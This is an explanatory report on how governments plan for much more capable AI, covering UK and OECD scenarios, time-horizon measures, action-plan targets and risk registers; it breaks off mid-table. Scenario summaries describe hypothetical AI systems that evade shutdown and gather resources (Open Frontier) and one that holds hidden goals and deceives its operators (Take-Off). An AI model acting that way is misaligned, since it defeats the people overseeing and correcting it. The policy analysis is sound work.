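# How governments plan for AI far more capable than today's: uncertainty, capacity and accountability

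## What does it mean for a government to plan for AI far beyond today's?

Several governments have recently begun to prepare for artificial intelligence (AI) that would match or exceed people at most, or even all, mental work. Nobody knows whether or when such systems will arrive, and experts' forecasts differ widely. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, world leaders asked for a shared scientific assessment of the most capable systems. The second edition of that assessment, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. Also in 2023, the UK government's science advisers wrote scenarios for AI's future so that ministries could test their policies against them. The current version is *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science).

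Other governments have done less, at least in public. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the US government had invested heavily in AI but had no robust contingency plans for future systems that pose systemic risks. That report grew out of a roundtable of about 80 people at the US Capitol. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025), written for the research institute RAND, Negele, Juijn and colleagues judged the strategies of the European Union and its member states to be fragmented and too small for the stakes.

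### Frontier AI, AGI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning and learning. Superintelligence, which is further off, is AI that far exceeds the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Definitions of AGI differ in important details. The GO-Science glossary defines it as AI that performs at or above human level on most cognitive tasks. An annex to the same document cites a stricter academic definition, under which the system must be able to do any cognitive task that a person can. Negele and colleagues count only "economically useful" work, which excludes tasks nobody pays for. In some of the GO-Science futures, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which counts as AGI under the glossary's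 definition but not the annex's. A minister who asked whether any scenario short of the most extreme one includes AGI could therefore get either answer from the same document.

GO-Science therefore advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on an AGI threshold, both because the term lacks an agreed definition and because AI could transform society well before anyone agrees that it has crossed the threshold. Systems will probably reach roughly human level in some strategically important fields before others. For example, a system that could find and exploit software flaws better than any human team but could not run a meeting would not meet any definition of AGI, but it would still be a problem for the ministry responsible for the electricity grid. Participants at the American roundtable largely agreed, and preferred to watch for particular abilities, such as automating a large part of research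 or working alone for long periods.

A threshold such as AGI does have political uses. Negele and colleagues think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, so they urge the President of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report". A single term may get a leader's attention when a table of abilities would not. The danger is that officials will wait for someone to announce AGI before they act.

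### What frontier systems can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps a day later. Progress is fastest on work like this, where a machine can verify success. Models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. AI is also speeding up its own development.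 METR studied this from inside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference.

Planners who want a number for this progress often use the time horizon, which METR researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR times paid professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve is log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log t, where t is the human time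 and p is the system's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p = 0.5. According to GO-Science, this horizon rose from about 50 minutes for the leading models of March 2025 to about 12 hours by February 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

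METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a system can run unattended. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person. A horizon of eight hours also does not mean that an office can hand over a day's work. One of the measure's main authors, in a note on its limits from METR (2026), points out that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

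The sharpest criticism of time horizons is about how well they predict AI's performance in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in real research. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The time horizon is therefore good evidence that AI is improving quickly at well-specified software tasks, but poor evidence of when it could do a tax inspector's job.

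### Risk and deep uncertainty

In the strict sense, a government faces a risk when it knows the possible outcomes and has a fair idea of their odds. Air pollution from coal is an example. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, cites estimates that respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed 23,600 people in the United States in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls. A regulator could estimate the number of deaths in the next year without knowing who would die, and could weigh the lives saved by cleaner chimneys against their cost.

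Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. One example is the date when AI will first be able to replace the programmers who build it. According to the METR note on limits, one well-known forecasting model gives dates from 2028 to 2050 depending on a single assumption about how far the growth of time horizons will outpace a steady exponential. Little data exists to settle that assumption, so a planner would have no basis for averaging the two dates and using 2039.

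GO-Science goes further and holds that more data cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. That seems too strong, since its own 2026 edition relies on measurements that did not exist when it wrote the first. More data can narrow the uncertainty, but they often fail to bring people to agreement, even people who have seen the same material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers remained quite unsure how to put it together.

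### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Officials who respond to deep uncertainty by waiting will find a technology harder to control later, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. Early in a technology's life, a government can still change its course but does not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Firms have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it, so both will resist a change.

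Regulation of new technologies has sometimes worked, although the Collingridge dilemma, taken literally, would make it hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes three kinds of success. In the first, a new product does harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine burns fuel and emits smoke that chemists already understand. The second includes nuclear power and civil aviation, where harm is harder to predict, but competent organisations run a limited number of facilities or highly standardised machines, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. In the third, the danger comes from scientific research itself and not from a technology that people deploy later. According to the article, control is much harder where a technology's capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined".

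General-purpose AI fits that last description well, and Shen (2026) argues that its fast development, opacity and spread across sectors make the Collingridge dilemma worse. The comparison with nuclear power still offers some encouragement, because a few companies build most frontier systems and GO-Science expects the market to stay concentrated towards 2030. That gives governments only a small number of companies to deal with. They lose much of that leverage when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies.

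Collingridge also proposed remedies, which Genus and Stirling think his many admirers neglect. He wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and stop any one system from becoming too entrenched to replace. These measures make later correction easier, which is useful to a government that expects to be wrong about something but cannot tell what.

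Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this problem specific to AI, which they call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge feared that a late regulator would have lost the power to control the technology, whereas Bengio and colleagues stress the damage that may happen while a government waits.

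They also give reasons to doubt that waiting will be enough to produce the evidence. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release, and developers have reasons to withhold important information. In METR's study of Anthropic, for example, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. A civil servant reading the published version therefore gets the conclusions but little of the support for them. Even a careful synthesis goes out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025, listed gold-medal scores on questions from a mathematics olympiad for school pupils among the notable advances, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came nine months after their report.

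### The documents and the bodies that write them

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which officials use to test plans rather than to predict. GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. A roadmap is a public plan that sets out steps, targets and dates towards a goal. GO-Science suggests one way to write it, which is to choose the future the country wants in 2030 and work backwards to what must happen first. A risk register is an official list of threats ranked by likelihood and impact. These formats are hard to combine. Anyone who enters advanced AI in a register has to rate its likelihood, which the scenario writers decline to do, and a roadmap needs dates even though the technology may not develop on schedule.

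Many kinds of public body take part in this planning. Foresight units, such as the one inside GO-Science, build scenarios and help other officials use them. AI safety or security institutes test frontier models and give governments technical advice; Britain's AI Security Institute worked on the 2026 scenarios. Ministries use the scenarios to make policy in their own fields. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care, for example, adapted three of them to test its plans for health and care. Defence committees, made up of legislators, examine military policy and spending, including the military use of AI. Legislatures pass laws, approve spending and question ministers. Audit offices, such as the National Audit Office in Britain and the Government Accountability Office in the United States, examine how the executive has spent public money and what the spending achieved.

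The value of these plans depends partly on institutional capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, information and legal powers a public body has. Speakers at the American roundtable thought their government had too little capacity to respond well to much more capable AI. Oversight is the power to inspect and correct a body, and accountability is that body's duty to explain itself and bear consequences. A government can have any one of capacity, oversight and accountability without the others. For example, a minister may answer every question a committee asks but have no staff who can judge a company's safety tests. Even a well-staffed institute that understands those tests may publish nothing a legislature could use.

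Buying AI from a private supplier also complicates accountability. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that a public body cannot pass its responsibility to the vendor, and should set out in advance what developers, the officials in charge of the policy, lawyers and auditors are each responsible for. Accountability is harder still when governments plan for systems that do not yet exist, because nobody can yet judge the planners by results. For now, a legislature or an auditor can examine only the planners' reasoning: which futures they considered, what evidence they used and why they chose to prepare for some things and not others.

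## How do official scenarios describe what AI may be able to do?

Readers can start checking a government's reasoning about future AI by looking at the scenarios it considered. In Britain, GO-Science has published five scenarios for 2030, along with the method officials used to develop them from a long list of unknowns. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, has published another set. Its scenarios cover AI's abilities in more detail but largely leave out the effects on society.

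### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The British method dates from 2023 and appears in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). With advice from more than 70 experts, officials listed 27 things about AI that were hard to predict, such as how much computing power developers could get and whether anyone could interpret a model's inner workings. They grouped these into five "critical uncertainties", or factors that are influential and highly uncertain: capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The two for capability were AI that answers requests under human oversight and cannot improve itself, and an early form of AGI that sets its own goals.

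Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. To narrow these down, the officials used morphological analysis, a technique for finding which values of several variables can coexist. They checked the 40 possible pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties for any that made no sense together. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way, so a few judgements can eliminate most of the possibilities. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, rather than the five they thought most likely.

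GO-Science acknowledged that allowing only two outcomes per uncertainty was "unrealistically binary", and it restored some detail when it wrote the scenario narratives. It wrote no narratives for the eight combinations that were not chosen in the vote, although they had passed the coherence test.

GO-Science kept this framework for the 2026 edition but rewrote the evidence and the narratives. After peer reviewers pointed out a problem with the old categories, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. That made six critical uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

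The ends of each scale mark what GO-Science finds plausible for 2030, so AI that scores 1 for capability is still well ahead of the AI of June 2026, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. A high score is not always desirable, because a 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers. Scores from the 2023 and 2026 editions are not comparable, because the bottom of the capability scale was a supervised chatbot in 2023 and is a system that automates many digital tasks in 2026.

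### The five British scenarios

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the headings of the GO-Science narratives, but an annex to the same document gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, which suggests that a one-point difference means little.

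The capability column contains only 1, 3 and 5 because the five scenarios rest on three trajectories. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the slowest trajectory, in which progress slows after 2028. Even so, by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. It handles well-defined office tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. But it has few original ideas, does not reliably keep skills it learns on the job, and sometimes needs a person to step in.

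In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, the current trend continues. AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. People set the direction, and AI works on its own within it. AI also does a large share of AI research, though shortages of computing power and good data bring diminishing returns.

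In the Take-Off scenario, AI research is automated and then speeds itself up. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, learn continuously, and coordinate with one another faster than people can supervise. Decades of scientific progress happen in a few years. These systems are close to superintelligence, but they have a large lead over experts only in some fields.

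Scenarios with the same AI can turn out very differently. In Slow Burn, defenders mostly keep up with attackers, and AI adds little to economic growth. In Open Frontier, models with published weights nearly catch up with the closed ones, which makes AI cheap for small businesses and criminals. Attackers automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, some of which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

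The two middle scenarios differ mostly in their economic effects. With the same technology, a finance ministry could face either a boom or a budget crisis. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most people rely on systems from two American companies, and employers automate as soon as they can. Unemployment reaches recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and much of the profit leaves Britain.

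GO-Science compares the speed of AI adoption in its scenarios with that of earlier technologies. In Slow Burn, AI spreads through business like electricity in the early twentieth century. In Open Frontier it spreads like the internet in the early 2000s, and in Augmented Growth like smartphones in the 2010s. Adoption in the remaining two scenarios has no historical precedent.

In Take-Off, a partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls the best systems. Close allies get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. The leading system picked up hidden goals during training and deceives its operators, who ignore warnings because they fear losing a race with China. Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom.

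The set lacks some important combinations. The only scenario that scores 5 for capability scores 1 for security, so a ministry cannot use the set to work out what it would do if superhuman AI behaved as intended. The 2023 edition came closer with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. In 2026 GO-Science merged that scenario with Unpredictable Advanced AI, because both dealt with AI that departs from its developers' intentions, and the merged version kept the lower of the two safety scores. The gap matters because mass unemployment and dependence on a foreign supplier would be serious problems even if the AI always behaved as intended.

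### The OECD's four trajectories

GO-Science treats AI capability as one of six uncertainties. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) deals only with capability. The working paper uses evidence up to October 2025 and interviews with nine technical experts. It does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

The official scenarios fall into four classes, each with a historical parallel. In Progress Stalls, the AI of 2030 is much like the AI of 2025. The parallel is passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 because drag near the speed of sound made higher speeds impractical. In Progress Slows, developers run out of easy gains, as the discoverers of antibiotics did after the 1960s. Progress Continues resembles Moore's law, under which computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades.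 Progress Accelerates resembles DNA sequencing, where new methods made costs fall faster and faster.

Hobbs and colleagues use nine indicators from a different OECD team to describe what AI can do in each class. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts built them. Each indicator has five levels, and AI is rated at the highest level where the best AI of the day performs robustly and reliably. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as looking up information with a search engine. At level 5, AI reproduces every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

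| | Language | Social interaction | Problem solving | Creativity | Metacognition | Learning and memory | Vision | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for late 2024 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Stalls | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Slows | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
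| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| AGI variant | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Superintelligence variant | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | >5 | 5 | 5 |

Metacognition here means the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and know what one does not know. Robotic intelligence means acting independently in the physical world, which draws on all the other abilities.

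AI may improve quickly at some things and slowly at others, and planners can see this in nine scores but not in a single capability score. Hobbs and colleagues explore this with two variants of each class. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, AI becomes creative and good at checking its own work but cannot durably learn anything new after training. In Digital-Only AI, it advances at mental work while its physical abilities stay at level 2. A ministry that hoped to relieve a shortage of care workers with robots would want to test its plan against Digital-Only AI, even if AI had become very good at mental work.

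The two most extreme variants belong to Progress Accelerates. The AGI variant requires level 5 on every scale, including the two physical ones. This is stricter than the usual definition of AGI, which covers only cognitive tasks and which Progress Accelerates already appears to meet. The superintelligence variant goes beyond level 5 on seven scales, but the table can't show how far or in what way because the scales end at 5. The OECD may later extend them to cover abilities that people don't have.

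The scales have other weaknesses, which the OECD acknowledges by calling them a beta version. Social interaction and creativity lack the decades of formal tests that exist for language and vision, so the experts filled the gaps with their own judgement. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. The starting ratings date from November 2024, and the scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

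### How the OECD paper projects task lengths

Hobbs and colleagues also described each class by projecting AI's time horizon to the middle of 2030. For software, they started from a horizon of 137 minutes, at a 50% success rate, that was doubling every seven months. In the Progress Continues class that pace holds, and eight doublings bring the horizon to 35,072 minutes. They report this as 24 days, counting all 24 hours of each day, but it equals 73 eight-hour working days, or more than three months of a skilled person's work.

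The other classes follow simple rules. In Progress Stalls the horizon doubles once more and stops. In Progress Slows each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates each takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

*d*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*) months.

With *d* = 7 and *r* = 0.9, the total stays below 70 months however many doublings there are, so a literal reading would make the horizon infinite in less than six years. Hobbs and colleagues stop their projections at a horizon of one month, beyond which they think the measure breaks down, and they call the 10% reduction "relatively arbitrary". This figure strongly affects the date of their accelerated scenario, which would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, and in 2034 if it took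 3% less.

Three of the four OECD classes correspond roughly to the three British trajectories. The fourth, Progress Stalls, has no British counterpart, because even GO-Science's lowest score represents AI well beyond that of 2026. Hobbs and colleagues thought at least some further improvement was likely because researchers had steadily found better algorithms, but they did not think the evidence ruled out a plateau.

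The two documents agree on the other trajectories, but this is weaker confirmation than it may seem because the two were not produced independently. GO-Science lists Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, among its outside experts. The OECD team interviewed nine experts, including a member of Britain's AI Security Institute, which worked on the GO-Science scenarios. Both teams also relied on METR's measurements.

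### No probabilities, no British policy and a short horizon

Like GO-Science, Hobbs and colleagues give no likelihoods, because they judged the uncertainty too great. The experts they interviewed mostly expected something in the range of Progress Slows to Progress Continues, but all of them found widely different outcomes plausible, and some doubted that AI would match people even within decades. People disagree about whether scenarios should state probabilities despite this uncertainty.

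The scenarios still contain some hints about likelihood. GO-Science expects the frontier market to stay concentrated, but in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete in it. This suggests that GO-Science considers at least that part of the scenario less likely than the alternatives.

Both British editions also leave out anything the UK government might do about AI, so that people can use the scenarios to test what difference a measure such as a new regulation would make. This makes the scenarios gloomier than a forecast would be, because, as GO-Science concedes, it is implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. Most of the experts consulted in 2023 thought that good outcomes would need government action, so that year's edition deliberately included no largely favourable scenario. GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 to balance risks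 with opportunities.

That addition fits poorly with the rule about policy. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes countries have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so an official using the scenario to test whether Britain should join such an agreement would find that it apparently already had.

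Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, count policy among the possible causes of each trajectory, so a government could bring about a slowdown on purpose or by accident.

GO-Science also had a practical reason for choosing 2030 as the horizon. It wanted to describe broad outcomes, because an account of particular models would soon be out of date. Each scenario ends with a short outlook to 2040, which GO-Science presents as much less certain. These outlooks make the milder scenarios less reassuring. After a Slow Burn, researchers might find a new design for AI that works far better, and institutions that had stopped expecting a breakthrough could be unprepared. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, but the laws and habits that protected jobs might not last. Transformation Economy could turn into something like Take-Off if AI research became fully automated.

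According to the OECD, AI could also advance quickly until 2027 and then plateau, and some experts who expect slow progress to 2030 still expect AI to reach the level of the Progress Accelerates scenario in a later decade. A government that sees slow progress by 2030 may just have more time to prepare.

### Limitations that the planners acknowledge

GO-Science prepared the 2023 scenarios in a hurry for the Bletchley Park summit that November, and warned that it might have missed some evidence or points of view. It also commissioned a small study of public opinion, in which participants ranked safety above capability and found AI's risks easier to imagine than its benefits. The experts it consulted thought a proper public dialogue would have to be much larger.

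The most consequential limitation of the 2026 scenarios is that none combines powerful AI with low adoption. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. GO-Science generally assumes that more capable AI will attract more users because it will be more reliable and people will trust it more. It concedes that laws, workplace habits or restricted access might instead keep powerful AI out of most offices, in which case fewer people would lose their jobs. GO-Science also says that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, but trust is only one part of the adoption score and has no scale of its own.

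The scenarios with high adoption and heavy job losses also assume that AI becomes much cheaper than employing a person to do the same job, that investment in computing keeps accelerating, and that Britain keeps its access to foreign models. They further assume no public backlash or large redistribution of income that changes employers' incentives. GO-Science calls these conditions highly uncertain and recommends more modelling. Energy and computing power could limit AI in many futures, including some whose narratives describe them as minor obstacles.

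The scenarios' focus on technology and politics leaves other gaps. Their narratives mention loneliness, inequality and the quality of jobs, but no scenario varies these independently. A ministry responsible for schools or families would have to do that itself.

### Backcasting, stress testing and shocks

GO-Science recommends three exercises for officials who want to use the scenarios. In one, called backcasting, officials work backwards from a desired future to write a roadmap, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. For example, they might want the international safety standards described in the Augmented Growth scenario. In that scenario, nobody can reliably confirm that countries are complying, and some may be cheating. The officials would therefore need a way to verify compliance well before 2030, and before that, an agreement among governments to allow inspections.

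In stress testing, officials start from a policy instead of a goal and ask where it works, where it fails and whom it affects in each of the five scenarios. Suppose a ministry plans to run a public service on one American company's model. In Augmented Growth, the plan works well, although there is competition for scarce computing power. In Open Frontier, the ministry may be paying too much, since open models are nearly as good and cost less, and attackers are ahead of defenders. Transformation Economy is riskier because two companies hold almost the whole market and access to the best systems depends partly on relations between governments. In Take-Off, the public version is about six months behind the frontier, and the most advanced system is deceiving the people who run it. In Slow Burn, the model works but needs more human help than the budget may allow.

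The ministry might conclude that it should keep enough staff to run the service by hand and write a contract that lets it change supplier, because both precautions would be useful in several of the futures. GO-Science compared its 2023 scenarios in the same way and found that reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely and cooperating with other countries generally looked worthwhile. After stress testing, the ministry still needs a decision method to work out how much to spend on such precautions and how to weigh a failure in one future against a gain in another.

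In the third exercise, officials look for shocks, which GO-Science divides into failed policies, broken trends and surprising events. A policy might fail if government and companies agreed on safety checks and then discovered that nobody can test a general-purpose system in every possible use. A trend would break if one company pulled so far ahead that its rivals could not catch up. A surprising event could be welcome, such as a worldwide agreement on safety standards for the industry. Officials ask how each shock would affect their plans and which scenario it would make more likely.

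### How the health department adapted the scenarios

According to the case study GO-Science published, the Department of Health and Social Care began by assuming that AI would be highly capable, and asked how Britain would deploy, govern and profit from it in health and care. It then reinterpreted four of the remaining uncertainties for its own field. The access question was whether the health system has the equipment and skills to use AI widely, and on whom it would then depend. The security question was whether rules could manage the risks without making Britain less competitive. The adoption question was whether using AI would build British expertise or tie hospitals to one supplier's platform. The global cooperation question was whether Britain builds its AI or buys it, and how much say it has over international standards.

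The department next chose the three scenarios with advanced AI, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to put the health system under more strain. Analysts asked the same questions about each one, which let them compare the answers across scenarios. Some questions were strategic, such as whether the health system was ready and who would capture the value, and others concerned the effects on hospitals, social care, patients, staff and fairness.

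Finally, the department interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people in the AI industry and other officials. It asked them whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and what opportunities and threats they presented for health and care. Researchers anonymised the transcripts, coded them by theme and used the results to refine the scenarios. The case study does not name any policy that the department changed as a result.

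Assuming high capability made the exercise manageable and focused it on matters the department can influence. The assumption was also a judgement about likelihood, which GO-Science had declined to make. The department was left with three futures in which adoption scores 4 or 5. It set aside Slow Burn and Open Frontier, where public attitudes discourage some uses of AI in healthcare, and so left out the two futures in which patients are most likely to refuse what the health service offers them.

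## How do action plans, roadmaps and risk registers treat the same uncertainty?

GO-Science could decline to give its scenarios probabilities, but officials who write a roadmap or a risk register have less freedom. A roadmap usually sets a target without stating how fast AI is expected to improve. Officials compiling a register have to either guess a risk's likelihood or cover the risk elsewhere, as Britain has mostly done with AI.

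### Roadmaps and their targets

Britain's main roadmap for AI is the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, an independent report that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in January 2025. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* summary by BCS, the professional body for information technology, notes that the government agreed with all 50 recommendations, some only in part. The most prominent target is for compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. In the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response, ministers promised to expand "sovereign compute capacity" at least twentyfold by 2030 to keep pace with growing needs.

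A year later, officials gave figures for this in an infographic for the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). British AI compute rose from 2 exaFLOPs (billion billion calculations a second) in 2024 to 21 in 2025, and the target for 2030 is 420. Meeting it would require capacity to grow by 82% a year, doubling about every 14 months. The stated reason for the target is that needs will grow, which would support almost any large number.

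The size of a twentyfold increase depends on the baseline. When ministers made the promise, the latest annual figure was 2 exaFLOPs, which implies a target of 40. The target of 420 instead uses the 2025 figure, from after the Isambard-AI supercomputer had opened in Bristol. It is therefore about ten times as demanding as one reasonable reading of the original promise, although the wording is still "twentyfold". Ministers have also been inconsistent about whether the promise covers the whole country's compute or only the public sector's.

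The UK Government's January 2026 review of its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* reports that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions. This figure measures delivery, not whether the actions still suit the AI of 2026. The review also says the AI Security Institute had tested 30 frontier models, but ministers have not tied the compute or skills targets to the institute's findings. The nearest thing to such a condition is a new unit on the future of work, which will advise on when the government should introduce new policies. Ministers have raised one target, for AI training, to 10 million workers by 2030, and presented the increase as the result of a partnership with companies and public bodies.

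America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, mostly recommends policies for the government to adopt and gives the private sector the leading role. It sets no numerical target for AI and does not forecast how fast AI will improve, but it recommends scenario planning for different levels of impact on jobs. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought that American efforts in general focused on today's uses of AI and neglected plausible future ones.

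China's "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, has firmer numbers. It calls for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for an "intelligent society" by 2035. The Federation of American Scientists notes that China's strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries than American firms do, since they emphasize frontier breakthroughs. An adoption target depends less on frontier progress than a compute target does, but it still depends on it. The agents that 70% of users have in 2027 might book meetings or might run a department, and either would count toward the 70% target.

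| Plan and target | Assumed pace of AI progress | Range | Date for revising the target | Condition for changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: compute up twentyfold by 2030 | Needs will grow; no rate given | "At least" twentyfold; no upper figure | None given; progress review in January 2026 | None |
| UK: AI skills for 10 million workers by 2030 | Silent | None | None given; progress review in January 2026 | None, though a new unit will advise on labour policy |
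| US: stay ahead in AI; no numerical target | Silent | Silent, except for scenario planning on jobs | Silent | Silent |
| China: adoption above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Silent | None | Silent | Silent |

The targets are hard to judge because a reader of the plan cannot tell which future they assume, or whether the planners considered more than one. If progress slowed after 2028, as in the Slow Burn scenario, Britain might own more machines than it could use well. In Augmented Growth, where compute is scarce, 420 exaFLOPs could be too few. In Take-Off, an American partnership controls the best systems, and access to models would be at least as big a problem for Britain as hardware.

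A good reply to this criticism is that a fixed target creates commitment. Supercomputers and power connections take years to build, and companies will not invest in them if they think the government may change its mind. The British government recently did so when it paused a publicly owned "exascale" computer. techUK's *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* reports that technology companies were puzzled to be waiting for a new plan when one had already been in place. The trade body warned that Britain could lose its opportunity to lead because of the delay. A target that moved with every new forecast might have the same effect, so the action plan's call for a ten-year investment commitment makes sense.

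The reply justifies fixing a number but not omitting the assumption behind it. Stating the assumption would take one sentence and would let a later minister see when it had failed.

### How Britain scores its risks

Compiling a risk register requires expressing uncertainty, because each risk gets a score. Britain's main assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The public version, the National Risk Register, now contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

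The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review the Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021, describes how the UK government assessed risks in 2019. Officials consulted widely to list the risks and assigned each one to a lead department. The department wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding the most unlikely extremes. It then estimated how likely that scenario was and scored the harm on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, the economy and essential services. Independent experts challenged the results, and officials plotted every risk on a five-by-five grid.

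Departments write one scenario per risk so that the risks are comparable. Otherwise, according to official guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, the assessment would compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others.

| Score | Likelihood (2026) | Impact (2026) | Deaths in the UK at the matching level (2020 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
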